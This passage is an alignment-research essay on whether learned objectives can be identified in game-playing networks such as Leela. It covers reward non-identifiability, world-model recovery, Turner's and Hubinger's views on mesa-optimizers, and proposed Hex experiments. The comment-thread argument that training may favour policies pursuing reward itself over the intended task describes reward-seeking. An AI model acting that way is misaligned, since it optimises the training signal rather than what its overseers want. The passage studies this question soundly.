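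Preferring the simpler explanation does not reliably identify the objective. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and reward, and adding two minus signs makes a program only slightly longer. Some useless explanations are even simpler. One gives a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 for anything else. Another uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy.

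Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about people, and an accurate explanation of a person's behaviour would have to describe their biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a person is therefore more complicated than the useless ones. This part of their argument is informal. Their mathematical results also assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest. They conclude that observers need some assumptions they cannot get from behaviour, such as that grandmasters are usually trying to win.

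Their observer knows the agent's entire policy but not how the agent computes it, which access to activations could help reveal. The "reward for whatever it does" explanation would fit an agent that follows a fixed list of responses well. But in the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues studied, Leela's choice of move depended on a representation of a later move, so a fixed list describes that computation poorly. Activations also helped Sandmann and colleagues distinguish solutions that Leela found but overrode from solutions it never found, which they could not have done from its moves alone.

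The two minus signs are less of a problem once someone can intervene on the network. If it attaches a number to each possible result, a researcher could raise the number for one result and see whether the network moves towards it. This would show whether the network seeks that result, regardless of whether we call the number a reward or a cost. But the researcher must first find these numbers, and nobody has done so in a game network that chooses moves without search.

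Reward shaping suggests a way to test how much activations can reveal beyond behaviour. Researchers could train pairs of agents on rewards that differ only by a potential-based shaping term until both agents play the same moves. If someone could then identify each policy network's reward from its activations, the networks would contain information about their rewards that their behaviour does not reveal.

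### Why behaviour can reveal the world

Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that behaviour alone cannot reveal both an agent's goal and its model of the world, because many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. Knowing one makes it possible to work out the other. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the environment and the behaviour to look for the reward. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) recovered the environment from the goal and the behaviour.

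Their agent receives a goal as an input, such as reaching one state and then another. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each of them. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal with up to *n* stages, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines each transition probability *P* with an error of at most

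√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when *n* = 11 and 0.07 when *n* = 101. Agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore have more accurate models, even if they often fail.

In this method, a researcher offers the agent two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. Suppose an action opens a door 70% of the time, and the agent will try it ten times. The researcher asks the agent to aim for either more than *k* openings or at most *k*, and repeats this for different values of *k*. A good agent picks the more likely result, so it chooses "more than *k*" up to *k* = 6 and "at most *k*" from *k* = 7. The researcher can infer from this switch that the probability is close to 0.7.

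Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main condition, but the recovered probabilities still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

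This theorem does not explain the readable boards in game networks. AlphaZero pursues one goal rather than many. A second theorem shows that an agent that optimizes only immediate results needs no model of its environment, but Othello-GPT, which predicts only the next move, still has a readable board. Moreover, Richens and colleagues recover rules for how the environment changes, rather than its current state. They recover these rules from the policy, so the result doesn't show that the agent uses them to plan.

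The theorem helps explain why goals are harder to infer. Because the researchers choose the agent's goals, they can count its successes and check whether it is as competent as the theorem requires. They can also compare the recovered model with the real environment. Someone trying to infer an unknown goal also has to assume that the agent is competent, but cannot check this by counting successes because they don't know what a success would be.

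### Whether there is an objective to find

Training might not produce a separate objective at all. It might leave a collection of tendencies, each triggered by certain features of the situation, that together earn a high reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes a related argument about policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. In a simple version of these methods, each action changes the network's weights by

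Δθ = α · *R* · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

where *R* is the reward that follows, α is the step size, and the last factor is the direction in the weights that makes action *a* more likely in situation *s*. A reward of 2 produces twice the change of a reward of 1, and a negative reward makes the action less likely. The formula uses the reward to set the size and sign of the change, but does not give it to the network or store it there. If a robot earns a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training might strengthen a computation such as "if there is rubbish in the centre of view, grab it". The robot does not need to represent reward.

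Turner argues in the essay that agents will probably not pursue reward for its own sake. They could still have other objectives, so the robot could still pursue a clean room. In a reply to a comment, Turner goes further and expects partly trained general AI systems to consist of "contextually activated heuristics of varying sophistication" instead of reasoning about one clear objective. Turner adds that this was not the point of the essay.

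The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments under Turner's essay that a policy that chooses actions it expects to lead to reward should get more reward than one that tries to complete the task, so training should come to favour the reward-seeking policy. But he agreed that learned policies are probably not purely optimising anything. Ordinary board games cannot settle this disagreement because only winning is rewarded, so seeking reward and seeking wins lead to the same moves.

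Hubinger and colleagues argue that an objective could form. They define an *optimizer* as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does not search. A network that relied on a very large stock of good responses instead of searching would not be an optimizer either, however well it played.

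They expect training to favour search when situations are too varied to prepare a response to each one. In their simplified model, training has a total effort *P* to divide among *N* kinds of situation. It can spend *f*(*x*) of this on building a search that adds *x* to the effort applied in every situation. The effort per situation is then

(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and a search adding 10 uses 500 of it. With 10 kinds of situation, prepared responses get 1,000/10 = 100 each, while the version with search gets 500/10 + 10 = 60. With 1,000 kinds, the figures are 1 and 10.5, so search is far better. The model assumes that preparing for one situation doesn't help with any other, which is clearly too strong for chess, where good habits carry over between positions.

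Hubinger and colleagues thought a network that played chess well without a search program would plausibly have to learn something like tree search. Leela partly supports this idea, since its network computes later moves and follows more than one line. But nobody has found the scores it uses to compare those lines, and its preference for safe moves looks more like a tendency than a goal.

Hubinger and colleagues also expected memory to make learned search easier, and the Sokoban agents, which keep their activations between moves, have the clearest plans of any network discussed here. These agents replace blocked routes, which resembles search, but Taufeeque and colleagues do not describe a separate score for each plan. Whether such an agent has an explicitly represented objective depends on how broadly one reads the definition of an optimizer, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that no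 general and precise definition exists.

The two views are closer than they seem. Hubinger and colleagues state that a trained network need not have an objective of its own. Chris van Merwijk, a co-author, commented under Turner's essay that reward affects a network only by reinforcing computations it already performs, and that their paper relied on this idea. The two sides still disagree about what training tends to produce, which experiments could help resolve.

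In an example from Levine, a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater makes a cold room colder. The thermostat's rule reaches the target temperature only while the equipment stays the same. Researchers could test a network in a similar way by training it on many variants of a game, with an input that describes how each piece moves, and then changing the rules to new combinations. A network with a separate objective and a good model of the rules should find new ways to win, while one with a collection of tendencies should often play moves that worked under the old rules. Failing this test would be ambiguous, since the network might have an objective but misunderstand the new rules.

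Editing the network could give stronger evidence. If a small change to Leela's activations or weights made the network play skilfully to lose, including through unfamiliar sacrifices several moves deep, it would be hard to deny that it has a separable objective. Playing badly would not be enough. Failing to find such a change would be weak evidence against an objective, because researchers might have looked in the wrong place.

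### Better tools

Researchers may simply need more time to find the objective. Othello-GPT's board looked hard to read until Nanda and colleagues changed the labels a year later, and a similar change might make objectives readable.

Few people have put as much effort into finding objectives as others have put into finding board states. Dumas and colleagues' search in Pong was only a first attempt, and Sandmann and colleagues' causal experiments covered one network. Methods for tracing weights are also improving, and in Sokoban they showed how a target starts a route, which probes had not.

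Without known objectives to check against, however, a better tool might produce more candidate objectives without providing a way to choose between them. And no tool could decide between two descriptions of the same computation that differ only by a pair of minus signs.

A fair test of progress would be whether a method chosen in advance can identify the goals of networks it was not developed on, before those networks make a move. If tools kept getting better at reading concepts and plans but did no better on this test, their immaturity would become a less convincing explanation for why objectives are hard to find.

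### Training agents that differ only in their objective

Hex is a good game for comparing the explanations directly because Hex and Misère Hex have the same boards and legal moves and differ only in who wins. Chess and Antichess would be a less clean comparison because Antichess also makes captures compulsory.

Researchers could train 200 pairs of networks, one pair for each game. Both networks in a pair would start from the same random weights and train on the same positions, but the results and recommended moves given for those positions would differ. Without shared positions, each network would see mainly the boards that its own style of play produces, and a detection method might pick up on those boards instead of the objective. The researchers would develop their method on half of the pairs and test it on the rest. They would also need networks with the same objective but different starting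 weights, to see how much networks differ by chance, and pairs whose rewards differ only by a potential.

| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| The method identifies the objective in new networks, though ordinary probes within each network cannot | The objective was hard to find because it was constant |
| Methods work when some objectives are known, but not without labels | Missing labels are the main obstacle |
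| The method separates Hex from Misère Hex, but not pairs with shaped rewards | Different rewards can leave the same policy with no readable difference |
| Copying a few weights or activations from one network makes its partner play the other game well | The networks have a separable objective |
| Only copying most of the network has this effect | The goal is spread across many tendencies |
| Newer methods succeed where older ones failed on the same networks | The tools were immature |

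A method could pass the first test just by detecting which moves a network is about to make, since a network that favours connecting its stones is probably playing ordinary Hex. The researchers should test the method on positions where both networks choose the same move, and compare its results with those of a person who only watches the networks play.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* reports a failure to identify tasks from networks' weights, but this is weak evidence about larger networks that share their starting weights. Soemers and colleagues' networks for Hex and Misère Hex would be a more realistic place to start, although the networks were trained on different games and nobody has compared their activations.
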